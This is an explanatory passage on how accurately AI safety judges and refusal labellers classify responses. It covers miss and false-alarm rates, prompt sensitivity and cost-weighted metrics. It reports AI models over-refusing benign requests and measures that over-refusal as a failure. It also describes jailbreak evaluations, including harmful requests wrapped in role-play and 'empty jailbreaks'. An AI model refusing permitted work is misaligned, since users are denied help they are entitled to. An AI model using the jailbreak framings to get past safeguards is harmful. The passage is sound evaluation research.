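Under the short prompt, Fanar, a Qatari model, had about 14 misses for every false alarm, but the set it judged had over four times as many acceptable responses as violations, so its miss rate was about 64 times its false-alarm rate. Gemini had fewer misses (189) than false alarms (224) under the same prompt, but its miss rate was higher than its false-alarm rate because it judged about half as many violations as acceptable responses. These counts are from the paper's own table and contradict its statement that Gemini made more misses than false alarms under every prompt.

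The type of violation may partly explain why Claude over-flags in one study and these judges under-flag in the other. A judge looking for leaked information can react to any mention of a name or a record, whereas the violations in *UDHRBench* are mostly presented as reasonable-sounding arguments about efficiency or public safety. But the judges also differ, and no study has run all of them on both tasks, so the cause is unclear.

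These rates cover only the clearer cases, because the table excludes responses that human experts had called "partially aligned". When the judges had to classify 711 of those as violations or not, using a prompt with the principles but no examples, GPT-4o-mini labelled 62.3% of them violations and Fanar passed 90.8%. A strict reader who counted these borderline responses as violations would therefore get very different recalls for the same judge than a lenient reader who counted them as acceptable.

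### How far the rates move for one annotator

Published figures suggest that an annotator's miss rate depends partly on the text it labels. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested three of Hu's guards and a fourth judge, built for the HarmBench benchmark, on 100 responses from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. Half of the responses were harmful. It also tested them on versions of those responses that a language model had rewritten in different styles without changing the content. Each cell in the table gives the miss rate first and the false-alarm rate second.

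| Judge | Hu's items | Original JailbreakBench responses | Same responses retold as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 34.5% / 4.8% | 4% / 12% | 2% / 18% |
| WildGuard | 10.9% / 13.1% | 2% / 12% | 12% / 6% |
| ShieldGemma | 50.2% / 3.8% | 50% / 10% | 70% / 4% |
| HarmBench judge | not tested | 12% / 22% | 36% / 14% |

Llama Guard's miss rate is 4% in *Know Thy Judge*, which makes it look close to the best guard available, but 34.5% in *Safety-Flag*, which is high enough to raise doubts about using it at all. The two datasets differ in what the annotator has to judge (*Safety-Flag* has many requests and statements as well as responses) and in the kinds of harm they cover. Eiras and colleagues add that some of the judges may have been trained on data like theirs, which would make the 4% figure in *Know Thy Judge* too optimistic.

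The last two columns show the effect of style alone. Retelling the responses as stories raised the HarmBench judge's miss rate by 24 points (12 of the 50 harmful responses), to three times its earlier level. A person who labelled the stories without seeing the original labels gave all of them the same label as before, so the harm was still recognisable. The judge's accuracy fell by only eight points, from 83% to 75%, partly because it also raised fewer false alarms. Three of the four judges missed more harms and raised fewer false alarms, while Llama Guard changed slightly in the opposite direction. Rewriting the responses as bullet points changed miss rates by at most two points. Each harmful response is worth two points, so the smaller differences mean little.

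An annotator's errors can depend as much on its instructions as on the text it labels. Hu repeated part of the *Safety-Flag* test on four models and three benchmarks with the answer letters swapped, so that (B) meant flag and (A) meant pass. In 4 of the 12 combinations, the model switched from leaning towards false alarms to leaning towards misses, or the reverse. On the moral judgements, OLMo-2-7B went from missing 80% of harmful items to missing 2%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. It apparently picked (B) much of the time, regardless of what (B) meant.

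All four reversals involved OLMo-2-7B or Gemma-2-9B, and Hu says both have a position bias. Llama-3.1-8B seems to have one as well. It still leaned towards false alarms after the swap, but its false-alarm rate on XSTest dropped from 97% to 33%. When the instruction was reworded but the letters stayed the same, the lean reversed in only one of the 12 combinations, but Llama's rate on XSTest again dropped, to 49%. So the finding that Llama flags 85% of benign content depends partly on the prompt used. Hu found the same leans with different random seeds and after leaving out any one benchmark, but those checks all used the original prompt.

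*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) looked at the wording of prompts in more detail. Zhang collected responses from six models to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench and had one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, label them under 12 prompts that all used the same definition of harm. The prompts varied in whether they asked the judge to assess each claim in a response separately or to give an overall verdict, and in whether they told the judge that it was a safety expert. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

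The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the 12 prompts, a difference of 24.2 points. Seemingly trivial changes in phrasing, with the same structure and framing, moved the share by up to 20.1 points. One set of wordings, which included calling the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", gave higher rates for most of the models. For GPT-4.1's responses, however, the rates never differed by more than 2.1 points.

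The study has no human labels, as Zhang acknowledges, so it can't show whether misses or false alarms changed. A stricter prompt that flags more responses probably catches some harm that the others missed and adds some false alarms. The study does show that the 12 prompts can't all have the same miss rate and the same false-alarm rate. A paper that reports recall for "Claude Sonnet 4.6" without printing its prompt omits a detail that may matter as much as the choice of model.

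### Which models researchers have measured

Most of these figures come from small or older models. Hu's six general-purpose models have between 7 and 32 billion parameters, the guard models have at most 9 billion, and the judges in the two audits include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer and larger models may well do better, but there is little published evidence on how many of their errors are missed harms and how many are false alarms.

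Some of the most recent results come from *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026), which tested 20 AI judges on 2,123 conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, that users had posted on Reddit. Each judge had to assign a conversation to one of eight types of harm or to "no-harm". GPT-4o was the most accurate at 86%, followed by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 83%, and Llama-3-8B was last at 26%. Most judges tended to flag harmless conversations. Naming the wrong type of harm counted as an error, so these accuracies don't show how often a judge labelled a harmful conversation "no-harm".

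These results are hard to apply elsewhere because of how Ren and colleagues chose the conversations. They included a conversation only if at least four of six smaller models had flagged it as unsafe. At least four models had therefore wrongly flagged every harmless conversation in the set, which probably makes false alarms much more common than they would be on ordinary chats. The set also excludes harmful conversations that fewer than four of the models flagged, so it probably understates how often judges miss harm. The human annotator revised the labels after seeing the judges' predictions, which probably brought the labels closer to those predictions.

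*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports only agreement and κ for Claude Opus 4.7, which judged whether each response matched a known unsafe answer. It agreed with two human annotators on 96 and 95 of 100 responses, with κ of 0.92 and 0.90. A roughly balanced sample would produce these values, so the miss rate can't have been much above 8% to 10% and could have been zero. That is a decent result for such a small check. But in the full study, the judge returned no label for 5% of the 6,920 responses, and the analysis counted these as non-matches. If unsafe answers were more likely to go unlabeled, the study missed harms that the check may not reflect.

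*Safety-Flag* uses its newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to check the benchmark labels. They relabelled 150 of the items, and the κ values imply that they disagreed with the benchmark labels on about 8 and 10 of them, respectively. Half of those disagreements were on the 25 items from one benchmark, Aegis, where the two models nearly always agreed with each other. This suggests that some of the Aegis labels are wrong or at least debatable, so some of the "errors" that Hu counts against other annotators may be correct answers. Hu doesn't report how many of the disagreements were flags and how many were passes.

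No published study appears to give both a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for frontier models released in the second half of 2026. OLMo's and Llama's error rates may not apply to these models. The split between misses and false alarms can still matter when accuracy is high. GPT-5.4-mini had the second-highest accuracy in the first table but missed 19% of the harmful items.

### Recall by type of harm and source of text

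Recall on harmful items has the same weakness as raw agreement, but across types of harm. It is an average of the recall on each type, weighted by how common that type is in the test set, so an annotator that does well on the common types can do badly on a rare one without much effect on the total.

The averages in *Safety-Flag* hide large differences between benchmarks. OLMo-2-7B missed 94% of the harmful items in BeaverTails but 16% of those in XSTest. Mistral-7B leaned heavily towards false alarms overall, but in BeaverTails it missed 38% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged only 22% of the benign ones. Four of the six general-purpose models leaned in the opposite direction from their average on at least one benchmark. A few of these reversals are small enough to be chance, since each benchmark has only about 100 harmful items, which gives a 30% miss rate a margin of error of about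 nine points. Mistral's and OLMo's reversals are too large to attribute to chance.

In the audit of the office assistant, false alarms depended most on the source of the emails. For answers with memory, false-alarm rates can be calculated from the published precision and error counts. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrongly flagged about 1% of safe answers to real emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, 17% of those to synthetic emails from a medical practice, and 29% of those to synthetic emails from a university registrar. The pooled rate of 16.5% is close to the medical rate but far from the other two. Al-Tawaha and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge treating normal professional routines as violations. They also note that models have probably seen the Enron emails in training, so the judge's low false-alarm rate on them may not extend to other real mailboxes.

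The judge's errors also varied by type of violation. It missed 1 of 62 breaches of confidentiality and raised 95 false alarms for that type, but missed 4 of 16 cases of inappropriate tone or content and raised only 3 false alarms. A miss usually means that the judge named the wrong type of violation, since it labeled only two unsafe answers as safe. Used to count violations, the judge would greatly overcount confidentiality breaches and might slightly undercount inappropriate answers.

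Zhang's results also differ by category. The share of copyright responses labelled harmful varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts, while the share in each of the other six categories varied by at most 5.4. Copyright made up a quarter of the requests, enough to account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the overall rate varied when all six models' responses are combined. The overall variation is therefore less alarming for anyone concerned about chemical weapons or cybercrime. The rate for harassment did not vary because the judge never labelled a harassment response harmful. This could mean that all the responses were harmless, or that the judge missed the same harm every time.

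Some categories are hard for judges because there is no settled view of what counts as harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges on responses to two groups of requests. The first group concerned violence, crime and similar topics. The second asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The judges were fairly close on whether responses in the first group were safe. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other five judges were much more lenient. GPT-4o-mini gave the same safety verdict on every response in all six languages tested, though it had also written the responses.

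Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no reference labels and measured only consistency, so their results can't show whether Haiku over-flags or the others miss harm. But whichever policy is right, at least one judge has a high error rate on regulated advice, and a test made up mostly of violent requests would not reveal it.

Papers that validate an annotator should therefore report recall separately for each type of harm and each source of text, along with the exact prompt. They should also give the counts, because dividing the data this way can leave few cases in each group. An annotator that misses 4 of 16 inappropriate answers has an observed miss rate of 25%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 50%.

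## When the label is refusal or compliance

Many annotators label refusals rather than harm. Whether a refusal is good or bad depends on the request, so there are four cases.

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Safe refusal | Harmful answer |
| Benign request | Over-refusal | Helpful answer |

The effect of a labelling error depends on whether the request was harmful or benign. An annotator that labels an answer as a refusal misses a harmful answer if the request was harmful, and falsely reports an over-refusal if it was benign. An annotator that labels a refusal as an answer falsely reports a harmful answer if the request was harmful, and misses an over-refusal if it was benign. A bias towards "refusal" therefore makes a model look safer and less helpful than it is, and a bias towards "compliance" has the opposite effect.

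Agreement calculated over both rows together can hide all of this. Suppose a model answers 100 of 500 harmful requests and refuses 20 of 500 benign ones. An annotator labels 15 of the harmful answers as refusals and 15 of the over-refusals as compliance, and gets everything else right. It agrees with humans on 97% of responses, with a κ of 0.94, and its total of 420 refusals is exactly right because the errors cancel. But it reports harmful answers to 17% of harmful requests instead of 20%, and refusals of 1% of benign requests instead of 4%. It misses three-quarters of the over-refusals, and the model looks better than it is on both measures. An annotator could make errors like these if it relied on the request instead of the response, labeling responses to dangerous-looking requests as refusals and responses to harmless-looking ones as compliance.

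Refusal rates have the same weakness when they combine different kinds of request. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design, in sets of three that differed mainly in how dangerous the target protein was. Grok 4.20 had the seventh-highest refusal rate overall, but it was the best at refusing the dangerous prompts while answering the benign ones. Three AI judges labelled the responses, and when all three disagreed, the most restrictive label counted. This rule favours the model on dangerous prompts, where refusing is correct, and counts against it on benign ones.

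### When refusals are rare

Current models refuse few benign requests, so measuring over-refusal has the same problems as measuring rare harm. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 1,000 benign requests (2%), and an annotator recognises 95% of refusals and 98% of compliant answers. The annotator finds 19 of the 20 refusals and wrongly labels about 20 of the 980 compliant answers as refusals. The reported refusal rate is 3.9%, nearly double the true rate, and about half of the reported refusals are false. Agreement is 97.9%, just below the 98% that an annotator would get by labelling every response compliant.

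These errors also make improvements look smaller. If the developer halves the true refusal rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 3.9% to 2.9%, and a model that never refused a benign request would still have a reported rate of 2%. On harmful requests, the same annotator underestimates the refusal rate. It would report 76.4% for a model that refuses 80% of them, because there are many refusals to miss and few answers to mistake for refusals.

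*CompOrca* (Glass and Miron, 2026) shows the effect with real labels. A language model called LongCat-2.0 made five passes through all 4.23 million examples in OpenOrca, a public training dataset, labelling each as compliant or noncompliant. It labelled 1.28% of the examples noncompliant in all five passes. WildGuard, one of the guard models that Hu tested, found 96.8% of those, but only 19.5% of its flags were right. On the examples where LongCat's five passes agreed, calling everything compliant would be 98.7% accurate, while WildGuard's accuracy, calculated from the published figures, is about 95%.

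The 19.5% may be too low, because some of LongCat's labels are wrong. One author checked 150 examples that LongCat had unanimously called compliant and found 4 that were not. If that share held for the whole dataset, there would be about 107,000 more noncompliant examples, twice as many as LongCat found, and some of WildGuard's "false" flags would be correct. Glass and Miron consider four cases too few for such an estimate. Their noncompliant class also covers much more than safety refusals. It includes responses that say a passage doesn't contain the answer.

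The human check also shows on real data that agreement can rise while κ falls. In a sample where half the examples had the noncompliant label, LongCat's unanimous labels matched 92.0% of the human ones, with a κ of 0.84. Reweighting the sample to the dataset's true proportions raises agreement to 97.2% but lowers κ to 0.44.

### Responses that are neither

Many responses, unlike those discussed so far, are neither clearly refusals nor clearly answers, and researchers have to decide how to label them.

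A partial answer is the most obvious case that is hard to label as refusal or compliance. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, counts partial compliance as compliance. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as refusal when checking its judges. The same partial answer to a harmful request would make a model look worse in the first study than in the second. Weidener and colleagues used a five-step scale from compliance to refusal, and found that 9 of 18 frontier models tended to hedge but still help on the most dangerous prompts. An annotator with only two labels couldn't record both the hedging and the help.

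Some responses open with a disclaimer and then give the requested content. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tells its judge to count these as compliance, since the model has produced the harmful material. A response that stays on topic but leaves out the usable details counts as a refusal. That seems sensible for measuring harm, though such a response may not contain any refusal. If a user asked a harmless chemistry question and got an answer without the details, an annotator following the same rule would record an over-refusal, while one looking for an explicit refusal would record a helpful answer.

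A model can also steer the user towards something safer, which *SomaliBench Eval* counts as a refusal, or go along with a harmful request but produce nothing harmful. For example, a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round safety training) might ask for a villain's speech that contains harmful instructions, and the model might write the speech but leave the instructions out. If this response is labelled as compliance and the study treats every non-refusal as a successful attack, the measured harm rate will be too high. Labelling it as a refusal avoids that error but misdescribes what the model did.

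*SpeechJBB* (2026) has enough data to show how much the choice of labels matters. It tests audio models with spoken harmful requests, and its judge, GPT-4.1, labels each response as refused, jailbroken or deflected. A deflected response goes off topic and gives nothing useful for the harmful goal. The paper compares the judge's labels with those of two human annotators, 360 comparisons in all. The judge and the humans disagreed 54 times, and 52 of those disagreements involved deflection. In the other two, one labeled the response as refused and the other as jailbroken.

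| Treatment of deflections | Agreement | Share "jailbroken" by human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Separate label | 85.0% | 32% |
| Counted as refusals | 88.6% | 32% |
| Counted as compliance | 95.8% | 70% |

These figures are calculated from the published counts, and the shares apply only to this sample, which has equal numbers of each judge label. Counting deflections as compliance gives the best agreement but the most misleading result, because it more than doubles the apparent number of successful attacks. The judge recognised 106 of 107 refusals but missed 18 of 115 cases of harm.

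*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that two AI judges agreed much more often on borderline responses after it reduced its three labels to two. At least some of that gain comes from discarding the distinction the judges disagreed about, so higher agreement after merging labels is weak evidence of better labelling.

Leaving out borderline responses doesn't solve the problem either. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two human raters labelled 240 responses and agreed after discussion that 132 were clearly refusals or clearly harmful. The other 108 were partial or ambiguous, so leaving them out would drop 45% of the sample. Even on the 132 clear cases, GPT-4o matched the humans only 78% of the time. Both percentages are probably worse than they would be for ordinary responses, since many of the 240 were chosen because automatic judges had disagreed about them.

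A written definition helps, but judges can interpret it differently. Glass and Miron gave LongCat's prompt to another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek agreed with LongCat on all 2,000 sampled examples that LongCat had unanimously called compliant, but on only 19.5% of 2,000 that it had unanimously called noncompliant. Most disagreements were over responses saying that the input didn't support an answer. DeepSeek usually called those compliant, which is reasonable if an honest "the passage doesn't say" is the best answer available.

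### A human audit with four classes

In two small checks, AI judges leaned towards labelling answers as refusals. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, one author labelled 100 responses, chosen mostly from those where judge errors seemed most likely. Two AI judges agreed on 89 of these, and their label matched the author's in 91.0% of those cases. By the published counts, they labelled 7 of 29 compliant answers (24%) as refusals, but only 1 of 60 refusals as compliant.

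*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports 95% agreement between its judge and human labels on 100 responses, with a κ of 0.857, but not how many errors the judge made in each direction. Humans had labelled 77 of the responses noncompliant. If the label had only two values, the judge must have called 3 of the 23 compliant answers refusals (13%) and 2 of the 77 refusals compliant (3%), because no other split fits these figures.

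*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) reports an audit that found a much stronger lean in the opposite direction. The judge was WildGuard's refusal label, and all the prompts were harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks. Two of the authors sorted 1,200 responses from four small models into refusal, harmful compliance, non-harmful compliance and incoherent text. They worked separately, without seeing the judge's labels, and then settled disagreements by discussion.

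The table covers the 1,148 responses that were coherent under both sets of labels. The paper reports the two error counts, and the other cells can be calculated from the precision and recall it reports.

| | WildGuard: refusal | WildGuard: compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: refusal | 590 | 212 | 802 |
| Humans: compliance, harmful or not | 10 | 336 | 346 |

WildGuard labeled 26% of the refusals as compliance, but only 3% of the compliant responses as refusals. Since every request was harmful, the 212 errors make the models look easier to jailbreak. They complied 47.7% of the time by WildGuard's labels and 30.1% by the humans' labels. On benign requests, an annotator with the same bias would miss about a quarter of the over-refusals and make the models look more helpful.

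The result doesn't seem to be limited to these four models. In another of the paper's audits, which covered 400 responses from 150 models, the compliance rate was 54.9% by WildGuard's labels and 29.7% by human labels, after weighting for how the sample was drawn. Chang and colleagues scale down their reported rates accordingly.

But WildGuard doesn't always lean this way. It recognised 94% of human-labelled noncompliance in the OpenOrca sample but only 74% of refusals here. One likely reason is that a jailbreak gives the model a role or a story. A response can stay in the role and still withhold what the user wanted, and the audit's guide told the human annotators to label that a refusal.

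It is harder to say how many of the 212 errors are really WildGuard's mistakes. Chang and colleagues argue that a difference in definitions doesn't explain the errors, because WildGuard's refusal class also includes responses that redirect the user. But their own labels leave some doubt. One author used "non-harmful compliance" 322 times and the second used it 114 times. In 152 cases, one chose that label and the other chose "refusal", and in 145 of these it was the second author who chose "refusal". The final labels matched the second author's in 214 of all 332 disagreements. A stricter or looser definition of refusal could therefore have changed the error count considerably.

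With four classes, nearly half of the authors' disagreements were between refusal and non-harmful compliance. Both are harmless, so these disagreements would disappear if the question were whether the model had done harm. They matter for a refusal label, which separates those two classes.

### How benchmarks came to measure both sides

Early jailbreak studies often searched for phrases such as "Sorry, I can't" and treated a response without one as a successful attack. Many papers reused a list of thirteen opening phrases that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Glass and Miron tried that list on OpenOrca, where it found 6.3% of the noncompliant examples. Of the examples it flagged, 81% were unanimously labeled compliant, since phrases like "I cannot" also appear in ordinary answers. Glass and Miron add that the list was designed for short, formulaic responses to jailbreaks, so its failure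 on a general dataset doesn't count against the original work.

Phrase lists also could not distinguish good refusals from bad ones. According to Weidener and colleagues, XSTest was the first benchmark dedicated to over-refusal, with 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* explains that XSTest also matches safe prompts with unsafe ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. OR-Bench expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts. Across the 32 models tested, safer models tended to over-refuse more.

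Other work in 2024 separated refusal from harm. StrongREJECT drew attention to "empty jailbreaks", in which a model stops refusing but gives the attacker nothing useful. WildGuard separately labels whether the request is harmful, whether the response refuses, and whether the response is harmful. Those labels are enough to fill the four cells at the start of this section and to identify responses that comply but contain nothing harmful. The refusal label alone, which Chang and colleagues use for their main results, is not enough for either purpose.

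### What system cards report

Developers now report both kinds of error in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety testing at release. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of harmful requests and refused 0.08% (±0.09 percentage points) of benign ones. A later card adds harder versions of both sets of requests.

Only 0.08% of Opus 4.1's responses to benign requests were labelled refusals, so the labeller can't have wrongly flagged more than about 1 in 1,250 of them. But it could have missed any number of real refusals. If it missed nine out of ten, the true rate would be about 0.8%, which is still low, so the claim that Opus 4.1 rarely refused these requests is fairly safe. Its rate is too close to its predecessor's 0.05% for a meaningful comparison. The same reasoning is less reassuring for harmful requests, where the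 labeller found harm in 1.24% of responses. If it recognised only half of the harmful answers, the true rate would be about 2.5%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a safe completion rate, rather than refusal, as its main measure for harmful requests. This rate is the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies allow. A partial answer or a redirection can then count as safe, and the annotator doesn't have to decide whether it was a refusal. OpenAI measures over-refusal separately and plots it against safety. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refuses fewer harmless ones.

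OpenAI has described an automatic grader that scores responses to both disallowed and benign requests. The Astra card's section on these results says that changes to the graders make scores from different cards hard to compare, but it gives no error rates for them. The card gives confidence intervals for its jailbreak tests, but these would normally reflect the limited number of prompts, not consistent bias in the grader.

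Such a lean could matter because several 2026 system cards describe a model handling malicious requests better and benign ones worse, or the reverse. On cyber-related coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refused more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of the models tested and refused malicious ones at the lowest. The simplest explanation is a real change in the models' willingness to help. But a grader could produce a similar pattern if, for instance, it counted hedging as refusal and one model hedged more than another.

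A grader's lean towards "refusal" or "compliance" is a weaker explanation for an improvement on both harmful and benign requests, because it would help one side and hurt the other. This makes OpenAI's claim about Astra somewhat more convincing, along with Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 5 combined high rates of harmless responses with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Grader error is still possible, since the graders for harmful and benign requests may have different faults, and the imagined annotator at the start of this section made a model look better on both sides at once.

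Users can also have more benign requests blocked than a model's over-refusal rate suggests, because the rate can leave out product safeguards. OpenAI ran its safe-completion tests on Astra without its product safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model rarely over-refused, but the version tested was Mythos, which has fewer safeguards and is open only to vetted users. The card also says that Fable's classifiers will continue to block some benign requests, and these blocks don't count towards the model's over-refusal rate. They can be common enough for Anthropic to advertise a reduction. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic says that Fable 5.2, released that month, triggers about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1.

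## Choosing a metric by what each error costs

Error rates alone don't always determine which of two annotators is better, since one may miss less harm while the other raises fewer false alarms. Choosing between them then requires judging how many false alarms are as bad as one missed harm, a number called the cost ratio, λ. At a λ of 10, missing one harmful item is as bad as wrongly flagging ten benign ones.

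If a false alarm costs one unit and correct labels cost nothing, the expected cost per item is

expected cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate.

The formula counts each kind of error as a share of all items and multiplies the missed harms by λ before adding them. The judge in *SARSteer* raised 43 false alarms and missed 3 harms in 500 responses, so its weighted error was (43 + 3λ)/500. The imagined judge with those counts swapped would have a weighted error of (3 + 43λ)/500. The two are equal when λ is 1, which is why raw agreement couldn't distinguish the judges. When λ is 10, they are 73/500 and 433/500.

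Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, says that every statistical learning textbook explains expected cost but machine learning papers rarely use it. The main exceptions are speech researchers, who use it to score systems that verify a speaker's identity. NIST, the US standards institute, also uses it in its regular evaluations of those systems.

### The flagging threshold

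The cost ratio also determines when an annotator should flag an item. Suppose the annotator gives an item a probability p of being harmful. Flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p, because the flag is a false alarm with that probability. Passing it has an expected cost of λp. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when 1 − p is less than λp, which means when

p > 1 / (1 + λ).

With a λ of 1, the annotator should flag anything more likely harmful than not. With a λ of 9, the threshold falls to a 10% chance of harm, and with a λ of 99 it falls to 1%. Elkan (2001) derives the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and points out that it can be right to treat an item as harmful even when it is probably benign. For example, a bank may sensibly block a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

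Elkan's version also covers cases where correct labels have a cost. In that case, λ is the extra cost of passing a harmful item instead of flagging it, divided by the extra cost of flagging a benign item instead of passing it. Say a person reviews every flag at a cost of 2, and a missed harm costs 5. A correct flag also costs 2 in review time, so catching the harm saves only 3, and λ is 3/2. Leaving out the review cost of correct flags would wrongly give 5/2.

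Mistakes of this kind are easy to make. Elkan found one in the cost table published with a dataset of German loan applicants. The table listed a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, even though the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal. Whoever wrote the table counted the lost profit on the good customer as a cost but measured the other entries from a different baseline.

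The threshold works only if the annotator's probabilities are calibrated, so that about one in ten of the items it rates at 10% is harmful. Language models tend to be badly overconfident. The six general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag* were on average 94% confident in their labels and right 74% of the time. Hu cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 with temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by one fitted number. This moves every probability closer to 50% but never across it.

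For that reason, Hu says calibration doesn't change the false-alarm and miss rates. That is true as long as the threshold stays at 50%. A team that sets the threshold at 1/(1 + λ) will get different labels before and after scaling. Scaling also can't repair a model like Llama-3.1-8B, which puts most benign items on the wrong side of 50%, because no temperature moves them to the other side.

Probabilities calibrated on a balanced test set are far too high for ordinary traffic, where harm is rare. For a balanced set, Elkan's correction multiplies the odds by π/(1 − π). It assumes that harmful items in the test set resemble those in traffic, and that the same is true of benign items. When prevalence is 1%, an item rated 90% harmful on the balanced set has only an 8.3% probability of being harmful. With a λ of 10 the threshold is 9.1%, so the annotator should let that item through.

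### Two judges and two constant labels

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compare two judges on 1,000 human-labeled responses, 83 of which (8.3%) broke a safety policy. Judge A missed 20 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B missed 36 and raised 69. B has higher accuracy and F1, but A has higher balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues conclude that A is the better judge and that choosing by accuracy or F1 would select the wrong one.

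The answer is less simple when errors are weighed by cost. The table adds the two constant labels and shows each option's total cost over the 1,000 responses, measured in false alarms and calculated from the published counts. The lowest total in each row is in bold.

| λ | Never flag | Judge B | Judge A | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **83** | 105 | 153 | 917 |
| 2 | 166 | **141** | 173 | 917 |
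| 4 | 332 | **213** | **213** | 917 |
| 10 | 830 | 429 | **333** | 917 |
| 50 | 4,150 | 1,869 | 1,133 | **917** |

A team needs at least a rough estimate of λ to choose between judges A and B. Never flagging gives the lowest loss until λ reaches about 1.5. Judge B gives the lowest loss from there to 4, and judge A does from 4 to about 39. Above that, flagging everything gives the lowest loss.

The switch from B to A happens at exactly 4 because A catches 16 more violations than B and raises 64 more false alarms, which is four for each extra violation caught. A is the better choice for a team that considers this trade acceptable.

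Ferrer recommends dividing the expected cost by the cost of the better constant label. A result above 1 means the annotator is worse than no annotator. With a λ of 1, this normalised cost is 1.27 for B and 1.84 for A. With a λ of 10, it is 0.52 for B and 0.40 for A.

### The cost ratio inside each metric

People who report accuracy or F1 may believe they have avoided choosing a cost ratio, but each of these metrics contains one. Here are the same four options again, scored on the usual metrics:

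| Metric | Never flag | Judge B | Judge A | Flag everything | Cost ratio implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.7% | 89.5% | 84.7% | 8.3% | 1 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 3.2 (starting from B) |
| F2 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 8.5 (starting from B) |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 74.6% | 80.7% | 50% | 11 |

**Accuracy** gives missed harms and false alarms equal weight, so its λ is 1. That weighting is unusual for safety labels, and it ranks never flagging first among the four options.

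**Balanced accuracy** gives each class the same total weight, so each harmful item counts for more when harmful items are rare. The implied λ is (1 − π)/π, the number of benign items per harmful one. It is 11 at 8.3% prevalence, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. Youden's J ranks annotators in the same order, so it has the same λ.

Youden wrote in 1950 that his index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this holds only when half the cases are positive. At 25% prevalence, one missed case counts as much as three false alarms, and at 75% it counts as a third of a false alarm. Smits finds it hard to believe that anyone weighs errors this way. For example, an oncologist wouldn't think a missed lung cancer less serious in men because more men have the disease.

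The same thing happens with safety labels. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, where about 72% of the checked responses were unsafe, balanced accuracy would count a missed harm as only 0.4 of a false alarm. A team that uses balanced accuracy and moves from a test set with 5% harm to one with 1% makes each missed harm count five times as much relative to a false alarm, probably without noticing.

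A team can also use J to set the threshold, and Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold that maximises it. For a calibrated annotator, putting (1 − π)/π into the threshold rule gives a threshold of π, so the annotator should flag every item that is more likely than average to be harmful. At 1% prevalence, that includes an item with a 98% chance of being benign. This may be fine if a flag only sends the item to a more careful check. Smits makes this allowance for medical screening, where a positive result only leads to a visit to a doctor. The rule would make little sense for a filter that blocks the user.

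**F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall on harmful items. Ferrer rewrites it, and the wider family called F-beta, as

1 − F-beta = (β² × missed harms + false alarms) / (β² × harmful items + flagged items).

The top of the fraction is an ordinary cost with λ equal to β², which is 1 for F1 and 4 for F2. But the bottom includes the number of items flagged, so of two annotators with the same cost, the one that flags more gets the higher score, whether or not its flags are right. For example, judges A and B have the same cost when λ is 4, but A flagged 196 responses and B flagged 116, so A's F2 is 0.60 and B's is 0.52.

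Because of that reward for flagging, the effective λ in F1 is above 1. Extra flags raise F1 if the share of them that are correct is more than half of the current F1. For judge B, with an F1 of 0.47, extra flags therefore raise F1 as long as they bring fewer than about 3.2 false alarms per extra catch. Moving to judge A adds 4 per extra catch, so F1 falls slightly. The limit would be 1.2 for an annotator with an F1 of 0.9 and 9 for one with an F1 of 0.2. The weight F1 gives to missed harm thus depends on how good the annotator already is, not on how bad the harm is.

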